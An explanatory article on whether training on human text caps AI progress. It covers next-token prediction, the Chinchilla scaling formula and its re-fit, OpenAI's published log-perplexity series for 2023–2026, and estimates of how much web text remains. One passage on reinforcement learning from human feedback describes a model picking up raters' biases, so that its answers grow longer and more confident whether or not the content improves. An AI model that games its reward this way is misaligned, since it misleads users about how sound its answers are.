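# How far training on human text has taken AI: the evidence from pretraining, post-training, olympiad mathematics and academic writing

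## What does it mean to train a model on human text?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on these models. Such a model gets most of its knowledge from web pages, books, scientific papers and program code that people wrote for other purposes. Its developers then train it further on examples of good answers, on people's judgements of its own answers, and on problems whose answers a program can check.

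Researchers have argued for years about whether training on human text has a ceiling, partly because "human text" can mean several things and the people who predict a ceiling do not all mean the same one.

### Predicting the next token

A model reads and predicts text in tokens, each usually a short word or part of a word. A developer fixes the vocabulary in advance, often at around 100,000 tokens. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which assign each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next after any stretch of text.

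Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The developer runs the model over a very large body of text, compares its probabilities with the tokens that actually followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. In *Thinking through how pretraining vs RL learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of a model that has read "The sky is" and assigned "blue" a probability of 0.001 per cent. Training strengthens whichever connections in the model made "blue" more likely, then moves on to the next token. Developers can use trillions of tokens because the text already contains the correct next token, so nobody has to label it.

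The standard score for this is log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss: the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. Lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Treat each word as one token, and suppose a model gave these (invented) probabilities:

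| Actual token | Probability the model gave it | Minus the natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| like | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The last column adds up to 10.13, and dividing by four gives a log-perplexity of 2.53. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, about 12.6, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among twelve or thirteen equally likely tokens. If more training raised the probability of "chocolate" from 0.02 to 0.08, the log-perplexity would fall to 2.19.

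The same arithmetic measures compression. An ideal code spends −log₂ *p* bits on an event of probability *p*, so the sentence would take 14.6 bits to store using the first model and 12.6 using the improved one. This is why, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) starts from the same equivalence and from the finding that models with lower training loss tend to do better on benchmarks, the field's standard tests. It infers that the benchmarks must be statistically close to the training data. That may be right, but the correlation would also appear if models that predict text better were also better at unfamiliar problems. Either way, a high score on a test that resembles the training text is weaker evidence of ability than the same score on new problems.

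The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that log-perplexity depends on the test text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Two developers' figures are comparable only if both used the same text and tokenizer.

### What a base model can do

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it continues the text it is given. Pachocki describes GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, as arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently, and credits its successor, GPT-3, with learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. If the prompt contains three English sentences with their French translations, then a fourth English sentence, the most likely continuation is a French translation of the fourth.

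A base model is still a poor assistant. If the prompt is an exam question, the model may well continue with another exam question, because many web pages list questions one after another. It can also assign a higher probability to a common mistake than to a truth that people state less often. Its training text includes both the work of good mathematicians and the homework of confused students, and it can produce either, depending on which the prompt resembles.

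According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training (all later training) lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge to a task. Pachocki also treats the later stages as ways to elicit what the model learned in pretraining, but grants that newer methods blur the line between phases. How much post-training adds beyond access to existing knowledge is disputed.

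### From base model to assistant

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model in the same way as pretraining, but on a far smaller set of chosen examples, each a prompt with a good answer. Developers commonly compute the loss only on the answer's tokens, so that the model learns to write answers rather than prompts. After this stage, the model normally replies when asked a question. People wrote the early collections of examples, but models now write many of them. For example, the chipmaker NVIDIA's page for its model *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B* lists synthetic data for code, mathematics, science and other subjects as the fine-tuning material.

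Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses judgements instead of examples. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. People are too slow to judge every answer in training, so developers usually train a second model to predict the raters' choices, then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The method suits tasks with no answer key, such as writing an essay. However, the language model can also pick up the raters' weaknesses. If they favour long and confident answers, its answers become longer and more confident, whether or not the content improves.

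Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the rater with an automatic check. The model attempts a problem, often writing out thousands of tokens of reasoning, and a program compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code that the model wrote. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable. Patel shows how little a model learns from each trial when it is still weak. If the model gives the correct one-token answer probability *p*, pretraining provides −log₂ *p* bits of information by revealing that token, while a verdict of right or wrong provides at most −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. For a model guessing blindly among 100,000 tokens, pretraining provides 16.6 bits and the verdict less than 0.0002. At *p* = ½ both provide one bit, and above that the verdict provides more. But an untrained model would almost never get that far by trial and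 error, which is why developers pretrain on text first and reward correct answers afterwards.

Test-time compute is computation a model uses while answering, without changing its parameters. The model can reason at greater length before answering, or make many attempts from which some procedure selects one. Users can sometimes set the amount. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's flagship of September 2026, offers five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, according to its developer page. None of this shows up in log-perplexity. In a passage quoted in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning (working through a problem in writing before answering) greatly raises a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity.

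### The kinds of human data

Human data enters at every one of the training stages, but in different forms and at very different cost.

The largest part is found text, which people wrote with no thought of training a model. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish an outline of what they train on. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 both put the text at more than 10 trillion tokens. That is the top bracket on the official form, so the true totals could be much larger. Both companies use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with pages that their own crawlers collect, and Anthropic adds printed works that it has acquired. Users' conversations are a hybrid category, because a model writes half of each one. OpenAI may train on chats from ChatGPT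 and its coding product Codex if users' settings allow it, and Anthropic may train on chats whose users have agreed or have sent feedback.

Commissioned demonstrations are answers that people are paid to write to show a model how to do something. OpenAI says it worked with experienced professionals to create data representing real knowledge work. A page of such data costs far more than a page from the web, so developers use it to teach what the web does not show well, such as how an accountant turns a messy file into a finished report.

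Ratings and rubrics are judgements about answers rather than answers themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes crowd workers who choose between answers, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among its post-training material. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually written by an expert, for scoring a long answer. A model can apply one rubric to thousands of answers, so a rubric spreads an expert's judgement further than a rating does.

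Another kind of training material is problems with checkable answers. Someone has to write the problem and supply either a solution or a way to test for one. A model can then attempt the problem as often as the developer likes without anyone's involvement, so a little human work yields a lot of training. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists private datasets that include mathematics and scientific reasoning, subjects with many such problems. None of the three companies breaks its total down by kind in these summaries, so outsiders cannot tell what share each kind contributes.

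Synthetic data is text that a model wrote or rewrote. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate some of the training data for GPT-6 Astra. It also used specialised models, some its own and some from other companies, for narrower purposes such as adding data in domains and languages where it is scarce. Google generated synthetic data with Gemini 3 models, and Anthropic used some models that it never released. These generators had themselves learned from human text, so synthetic data derives indirectly from human writing. How much it can add depends on what happens between generation and training. A model's paraphrase of an encyclopedia article contains no facts beyond those in the article and those the model had already learned. But if a model generates a thousand attempted solutions and a program keeps only the forty correct ones, the check adds information that the generator did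 not have.

Some training data also falls into more than one category. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models asks developers how they acquire their data. The questionnaire in its *Google Transparency Report* lists reinforcement learning from human feedback under two headings, because the model writes the answers and people annotate them.

The most capable AI models of 2026, known as frontier models, are not trained on human text alone. GPT-6 Astra was also trained on over a billion images and over a million hours each of audio and video, some of it as transcripts and captions, and on its predecessors' output. "Trained on human text" is shorthand for a system whose knowledge comes mainly from human writing, directly or through other models, and whose later training still relies partly on human judgement.

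### Three meanings of a ceiling

The supply limit is the claim that progress will stop because there is no more useful human text to train on. Whether it is true depends on how much text exists, how much of it is useful, how fast developers are using it up, and whether models still learn anything from a second or third pass over the same text.

A second claim is that prediction error cannot fall to zero. Suppose that people finish the sentence "I really like" in ten equally common ways. A perfect model gives each ending a probability of 0.1 and has a loss of ln 10, or 2.30, on that token. Further training cannot lower this loss, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the writers. In general, the expected loss is the entropy of the text (the unpredictability that even a perfect predictor would face) plus the extra loss from the model's own errors, and training can reduce only the extra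 loss.

Nobody knows how high this floor is for ordinary text. In the passage Mint quotes, Pachocki says OpenAI does not know it for its own test data either. He expects that near the floor, perplexity will improve by smaller amounts, but each improvement will bring a larger leap in intelligence. This conjecture is hard to test because a flattening curve looks much the same whether a model is approaching the floor or its developer has run out of ways to improve it.

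The imitation limit is the claim that a model trained on human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. "The people who wrote it" could mean the average writer, the best specialist in each field, or all the writers pooled. A model might easily surpass the average writer without ever matching the pooled ability of them all.

These three kinds of ceiling need not occur together. A developer could run out of fresh text while the loss was still well above its floor, and a model could in principle predict text almost perfectly without ever proving a theorem that was new to the people who wrote it. Evidence for one kind of ceiling is therefore not automatically evidence for another.

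### Why mathematics and academic writing

Mathematics is an obvious place to look for abilities beyond copying, because a proof is either valid or invalid. The International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for secondary-school students, sets six new problems each year and awards up to seven points for each under a marking scheme. Using new problems limits contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. If a model writes a formal proof in a language such as Lean, a program checks every step, so the result doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. However, the test is narrow, because Olympiad problems have short solutions that the organisers already know and that a student must be able to find in a few hours.

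A program can check only part of what makes long-form academic writing good. It can confirm that a cited paper exists, but not that a literature review is fair to the work it covers or that an argument is worth making. Those judgments come from expert readers, who often disagree, or from models applying rubrics that experts wrote. The scores are therefore less reliable, and a fluent text can score higher than it deserves.

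Olympiad mathematics and academic writing are useful to compare because both are abundant in the training text, but automatic rewards are much easier to build for mathematics. If models surpass the people they learned from in mathematics but still write mediocre papers, the bottleneck is more likely a shortage of reliable checks than a shortage of text, which would affect both. If models stall at the level of good human work in both, it would be considerably more believable that imitation limits them.

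## Has learning to predict text stopped improving?

Models were still getting better at predicting text, according to the figures that developers had published by December 2026. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed between early 2023 and the end of 2025, when talk of a plateau was loudest, and then fell steeply in 2026. The cause of the fall and its importance are less clear. Judging either requires knowing how loss normally changes as a model grows, and researchers have a formula for that.

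### The Chinchilla formula

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along a smooth curve as a developer adds parameters, training tokens and computation. They advised spending most of any extra computation on a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind revisited that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results:

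L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. A/Nᵃ is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/Dᵇ is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. E stays the same whatever the developer does.

Hoffmann and colleagues then built a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, so the size penalty is 406.4 / 4,870, or 0.083. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,520, so the data penalty is 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.

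DeepMind's previous large model, Gopher, had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so the two models needed about the same amount of computation. The formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, and Chinchilla did beat it on most tests. Gopher was too big for the amount of text it was trained on. After this result, developers who wanted a better model had to find more text as well as more chips, which is a large part of why people began to worry about running out of text.

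The published constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and You, researchers at the AI forecasting institute Epoch, recovered the data points from a chart in DeepMind's paper and fitted the formula again in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024). The original constants fitted those points poorly. The original error margins were also implausibly narrow: DeepMind would have needed over 600,000 training runs to justify them and had probably made fewer than 500. The new fit has E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. For Chinchilla, the two versions compare as follows:

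| Part of the loss | DeepMind's constants | Epoch's re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |

### What E says about a floor

If N and D grew without limit, both penalties would approach zero and the loss would approach E. E is therefore an estimate of the text's entropy, the lowest prediction error possible. DeepMind's estimate of E corresponds to a perplexity of 5.4, and Epoch's to 6.2.

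The two fits differ by only 0.03 in the loss they predict for Chinchilla, but by 0.13 in their estimates of E, the floor that loss approaches as models and data grow. Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 above the floor with DeepMind's constants and 0.16 above it with Epoch's. The floor is so uncertain because nobody has trained a model anywhere near it. The models used for the fit had at most 16 billion parameters, and E comes from extending their curve to infinite model size and data.

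E can also include errors that have nothing to do with the text. If every model in the sample handled long documents badly, for example, scaling within the sample would not remove that error, and the fit would count it as part of the floor. A better-designed model could then score below E. E also applies only to one collection of text and one tokenizer. OpenAI's recent scores are all below 1, but they come from a test on program code, which is much more predictable than prose, so they don't show that its models have gone below the Chinchilla floor.

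The formula also predicts that the loss will fall slowly even when it is well above the floor. With Epoch's constants, using ten times Chinchilla's computation, with parameters and tokens increased by the same factor, would lower the loss from 1.97 to 1.92. Another tenfold increase would lower it by less. So a loss curve that flattens over time is weak evidence of a limit unless one also knows how fast the developer was increasing computation.

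### "Peak data" and GPT-4.5

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024, gave the best-known statement of the doubt at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that December, when he said that pretraining as the field knew it would end. He argued that computation keeps growing because chips and data centres improve, but there is only one internet. He called this "peak data" and compared training text to fossil fuel. He was describing a limit on the supply of text, and did not claim that models had reached the floor on prediction error. He expected further progress to come from synthetic data, more computation at answering time and AI agents.

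Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model to that date, and many observers took it as confirmation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, introduced it as a giant, expensive model that would not excel on benchmarks. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that its pretraining used about ten times as much computation as GPT-4's, and found it a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to pin down. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens to use it through the company's programming interface, thirty times the price of its standard model, GPT-4o, and withdrew it from the interface within five months.

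However, OpenAI's own scores from the launch look less like a plateau. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, GPT-4o answered 9.3 per cent of the problems correctly and GPT-4.5 answered 36.7 per cent, without any special training in reasoning. This large gain from more pretraining looked small because o3-mini, a much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scored 87.3 per cent. Reinforcement learning helped far more per dollar than additional pretraining did.

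Epoch's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. It suggests that OpenAI found post-training a better investment, and quicker to scale up on a smaller model. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the figures, so this is an outside estimate. If the estimate is right, the modest gain in raw knowledge from GPT-4 to GPT-5 doesn't show what scaling could do, because OpenAI hadn't made the base model much bigger.

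### OpenAI's measurements

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. All the scores come from one test set, which the company had held out of training and used for years as its main measure of progress. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4, in March 2023, about 0.91. According to Mowshowitz, who went through the points on OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, though it was released almost three years later. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 in early 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 0.76, and an unreleased internal model did better.

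Log-perplexity is easier to picture as a probability. Raising *e* to the power of minus the loss gives the typical probability, strictly the geometric mean, that the model assigned to the token that actually came next:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.76 | 47% |

An improvement of seven percentage points in three and a half years makes a large difference over a whole text, because the differences at each token multiply. Over 100 tokens, about ten lines of code, a fall of 0.15 per token means that GPT-6.2 gives the actual text roughly four million times the probability that GPT-4 gave it.

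The average also doesn't show where the improvement happened. Much of a program is nearly certain once the programmer has started a line: closing brackets, repeated variable names, standard phrases. If both models predict half the tokens almost perfectly, GPT-4's typical probability on the other half would be 16 per cent and GPT-6.2's 22 per cent, a relative improvement of more than a third on the tokens that require some understanding of what the programmer is trying to do.

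In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Ajeya Cotra and Jean-Stanislas Denain (2026) of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series. The series covers 13 models, and they left out the internal one. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If anything, the earlier rate overstates progress for most of that period, because the loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, which would have taken more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. After GPT-4 came out, the loss OpenAI reported changed very little until 2026.

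GPT-4.5 was the exception. Mowshowitz puts its score close to that of GPT-5.5, a model from well into the 2026 recovery, and attributes the score to GPT-4.5's greater size. So OpenAI's most ambitious attempt at scaling lowered the loss, as expected from the Chinchilla formula, even as people concluded from the model's reception that scaling had stopped working. OpenAI then went back to base models that predicted text less well.

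### How far to trust the curve

All of these scores are for code. Cotra and Denain describe the test set as coming from OpenAI's own codebase, so the scores measure how well models predict the work of one company's programmers. An AI developer can improve them without improving much else, for example by putting more code in the training data. The chart therefore doesn't show whether models are still learning from essays, histories and scientific papers.

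A change of tokenizer also complicates the comparison. OpenAI's tokenizer had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and about 200,000 from GPT-4o onwards. A larger vocabulary usually cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. If the new tokenizer needed 5 per cent fewer tokens for the test code, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If it didn't, the change would have hidden some real progress in 2024 and 2025, when the scores look flat. It would not explain the fall in 2026, because OpenAI switched tokenizers two years earlier.

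The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports the objection, doubts it, but grants that it is possible and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The small size is less of a problem for comparing models, because they are all tested on the same text, and unusually easy text would be easy for all of them. But a small set could favour models that are familiar with a narrow style of programming. If OpenAI's programmers used its models to write some of the code in the test set, newer models trained on the same models' output would predict that code better for reasons unrelated to general ability. It is not publicly known whether the set contains any such code.

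Microsoft provided a partial check by running its own base model, MAI-2 Base, on the same test set with OpenAI's permission. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, gave the result as 0.819, about level with the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable because MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer. A second developer, with its own training run, had also scored well below GPT-4's 0.91, which is evidence against the idea that the 2026 improvement came entirely from some peculiarity in how OpenAI trains. This evidence is limited because Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI and the test set is still OpenAI's code.

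Anthropic followed in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which shows that its own pretraining loss has also fallen over time. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 work on scaling laws. The two companies' curves can't be compared point by point because the companies use different tests. Suleyman suggests that labs might remove the effect of different tokenizers by reporting bits per byte, which is the number of bits needed to store a text using the model, divided by the text's length in bytes.

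Better measurement alone would not show how much a lower loss improves what a model can do. OpenAI makes the strongest claim that it does, through its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He links coherent conversation to a loss of about 0.99, productive step-by-step reasoning to 0.91, and new results in research mathematics to 0.76. He expects further leaps between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability reaches one half, but does not know what they will be. He also says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This seriously weakens the claim, because a prediction that something new will appear at each level is very hard to refute if the ability is named only afterwards.

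Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics but not the inference. Loss fell and mathematical ability rose over the same months, but OpenAI was improving nearly everything else then too. GPT-4.5 is evidence against a simple link between loss and mathematical ability. It had a lower loss than OpenAI's other base models of its time, yet it was far worse at contest mathematics than a small model with reasoning training. Kaplan's position seems about right. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it leaves out everything the model gains from reinforcement learning. A lower loss gives later training a stronger model to start from, but it is not enough to predict how well the finished product will do on any particular task.

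### Progress without a falling loss

OpenAI's products improved a lot between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so if its base models hardly improved at prediction over that period, something else must explain the gains. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for about a year after March 2023. According to Epoch AI, no model has led for that long since, and the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's reasoning model o1, lasted little more than three months. Developers were overtaking one another faster during the years when OpenAI's loss was flat.

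Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. That is probably right about the abilities of the finished products, but it leaves out how much more efficient pretraining was becoming. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Developers achieved this with better model designs, training procedures and data. If the same rate held for the 33 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI could by the end have trained a model equal to GPT-4 with about a seventeenth of the computation.

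A company in that position can use the savings to reach a lower loss or to offer a cheaper model. OpenAI's prices suggest that it mostly chose the cheaper model. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens at launch, and GPT-5 cost $1.25. Prices also reflect competition and better chips, so the 24-fold drop overstates the gain in efficiency, but it would be hard to explain if the pretraining team had stopped making progress. A smaller base model also reduces the compute needed for each attempt in reinforcement learning.

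GPT-6.2 later reached 0.76 on the same test, so the plateau at about 0.9 was not the floor, whether or not it was deliberate. People who concluded from the disappointments of 2024 and 2025 that models had little left to learn by predicting text were wrong, at least about code.

### Where the 2026 gain came from

In a footnote reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term research and investment in computation, and only partly to AI systems automating the work. The company adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. If automation had caused most of the acceleration, the new pace might last, because each better model could speed up work on the next one. A burst caused by investments maturing at the same time need not repeat.

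gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues for the burst and criticises METR's report for leaving it out. The argument rests on public information. OpenAI reportedly struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model with the internal name Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That is almost exactly where METR's line bends. By then the company also had far more computation available than its last successful large run had used, so it could scale up several times in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave enough time for another large run, which outsiders think takes three or four months. The author presents this as the hypothesis to beat and does not claim to have proved it.

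It is a good hypothesis and fits OpenAI's footnote, but the data cannot yet confirm it. METR's steep line covers only a few models over less than a year, which is too little to distinguish a one-off catch-up from a lasting faster trend. The next few models will make the difference clear. If gw is right, the yearly fall should drop back well below 0.156 once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the gain came from more computation and how much from better methods, because the company plotted loss against date. Raschka asks for the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. More computation would explain the improvement if the 2026 models lay further along the same curve as the older ones, and better methods or data would explain it if they lay below that curve.

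Even the total size of the gain is uncertain, because it depends on the unknown floor. In the Chinchilla formula, with parameters and tokens in the best balance, the loss above the floor is proportional to computation raised to a power of about −0.18, using Epoch's constants. That exponent can be applied to OpenAI's test, but only as an illustration. If the floor were 0.2, going from GPT-4's 0.913 to GPT-6.2's 0.761 would be equivalent to using about four times as much computation. The multiple would be 13 with a floor of 0.5, and about 1,100 with a floor of 0.7.

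That better methods can make a large difference is the message of Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). Magic, a start-up building AI systems for programming, claims to have matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the best models whose parameters anyone can download, with about a fiftieth of the training computation and at a cost of roughly $0.5 million. It then spent about $4 million on a larger run. The results are in bits per byte, where lower is better, on texts that Magic says it kept out of training:

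| Test text | Magic's smallest run | Next | Next | Largest run | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.246 | 0.222 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.202 |
| Research papers | 0.527 | 0.463 | 0.407 | 0.383 | 0.404 |
| Worked mathematics | 0.890 | 0.770 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 0.678 |

Magic reported these figures about its own product. It also built the tests, partly from its own codebase, and another company's model wrote the worked mathematics. Magic removed test documents that overlapped with its training data and asked an outside firm, Fireworks, to confirm the rival models' scores, but nobody has reported a similar check of Magic's own scores. If the figures are accurate, they are useful here because they cover prose as well as code, and the loss on research papers was still falling at the largest size, though more slowly. On each of the three kinds of text, the last run brought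 less than half the improvement of the run before it.

Magic says the saving came from tens of changes to the model's design, the training procedure and the choice of data. A breakdown by subject suggests that the choice of data mattered. Magic's recipe comes out 120 times as efficient as DeepSeek V4 Pro on computer-science papers, 48 times on engineering, 29 times on physics and 21 times on mathematics. A better training procedure should help with all subjects about equally, whereas training on text that resembles the test material for a subject helps most with that subject. Magic mainly wants to predict code and AI research, and it deliberately gives less weight to local news, sport and facts about notable people. Some of the apparent gain in efficiency is therefore specialisation.

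The same may be true of OpenAI's 2026 models. Raschka expects developers to keep finding gains in unglamorous decisions such as how much code to include, and training on more code would lower the loss on a test made of code. Computation and method probably account for much of the fall in loss, since OpenAI credits them and the timing fits. But a developer can also lower the loss without new human writing, by choosing its text better, repeating the best of it or having a model write more.

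## Is human text running out, and can the same text teach more?

The public web probably still holds more usable text than any developer has disclosed using. How much more is uncertain because the estimate has a tenfold margin of error, and the useful amount also depends on how many times a model can learn from the same page. For some years the field's rule of thumb was that training on a text four times is nearly as good as training on four times as much text. Experiments from 2026 support training on the same text twice, but the value of further passes depends on the model's size and how its developer trains it.

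### How much text there is

The best-known estimate comes from Epoch's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; largely rewritten in 2024). It uses Google's index as a stand-in for the public web and puts it at about 250 billion pages. The average page in Common Crawl has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, which gives a total of roughly 440 trillion tokens. Because each figure is uncertain, Villalobos and colleagues ran simulations that drew each one from a range, and got a median of 510 trillion. Their 95 per cent interval is wide, from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, mainly because nobody outside Google knows how many pages the index has.

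Much of that text is spam, boilerplate or near-copies. Earlier experiments had produced better models by filtering out most of a web crawl, so Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10 and 40 per cent of the text left after removing duplicates. Taking 20 per cent leaves about 100 trillion tokens. They then multiplied by three to five, since a model also learns from further passes over the same text. That gives 300 to 500 trillion, which Epoch AI rounds to about 300 trillion, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At least two-thirds of the estimate therefore comes from counting the same text more than once.

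The date comes from comparing this stock with demand. Across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, and the largest in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. If that growth continues, the largest will have 58 trillion tokens in 2026, 138 trillion in 2027 and 332 trillion in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues averaged this projection with one based on computation. If a developer uses 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla did, and training N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations, the best number of tokens for a budget of C operations is √(20C/6). They expected a run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 2028, which would need about 410 trillion tokens. Their median date for using the whole stock is therefore 2028, with an 80 per cent interval of 2026 to 2032.

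Developers can bring that date forward by choosing small models. A small model is cheaper to run, so a company with many users may train it on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends. SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, was pretrained on 11.2 trillion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). That is about 3,700 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI expected developers to use up the stock by 2027 if they trained frontier models at five times the Chinchilla ratio, and by 2025 at a hundred times the ratio.

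These dates are uncertain, since Epoch has already had to revise its forecast. The 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, because it counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than collections of books and papers, and that repetition does little harm. Those two findings alone moved the predicted date by four years.

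### What the estimate leaves out

The largest omission is private text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all of it would postpone the date when text runs out by only a year and a half, because demand in their projection more than doubles every year. It would also seriously breach privacy, and competing companies hold the text. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, so paying people to write is no substitute.

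Villalobos and colleagues considered the web's images and video too little to prevent a shortage of training data. Counting each image or second of video as 30 tokens, they estimated that the web holds 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video. It is also unclear whether a model can learn from pictures what it would have learned from prose. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, claims in the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) that training on text and images together improves a model's abilities in both, but this does not show that images can replace text.

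The estimate could also be too high, because it treats every indexed page as available even though publishers have been closing their sites to AI crawlers. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *Consent in Crisis* (2024), found that within a single year site owners had put about 5 per cent of the text in C4, a widely used web collection, off limits to crawlers. Among C4's most important and actively maintained sources, the share was 28 per cent. These restrictions mostly affect new text, since archives still hold older copies, and they especially limit access to the professional writing that developers most want.

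### What developers have used

Few leading developers publish exact totals, but several makers of downloadable models do:

| Model | Year | Training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 2024 | 15 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 2025 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 2025 | 36 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 2025 | 40, including images |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 33 |
| Motif 3 (Motif Technologies) | 2026 | 12.5 |
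| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | 2026 | 8.2 |

The Kimi K2 figure is from the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), and the DeepSeek figure is from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Moonshot did not share the data for its much larger Kimi K3 when it launched the model in July 2026, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. OpenAI and Anthropic say only that they used more than 10 trillion tokens.

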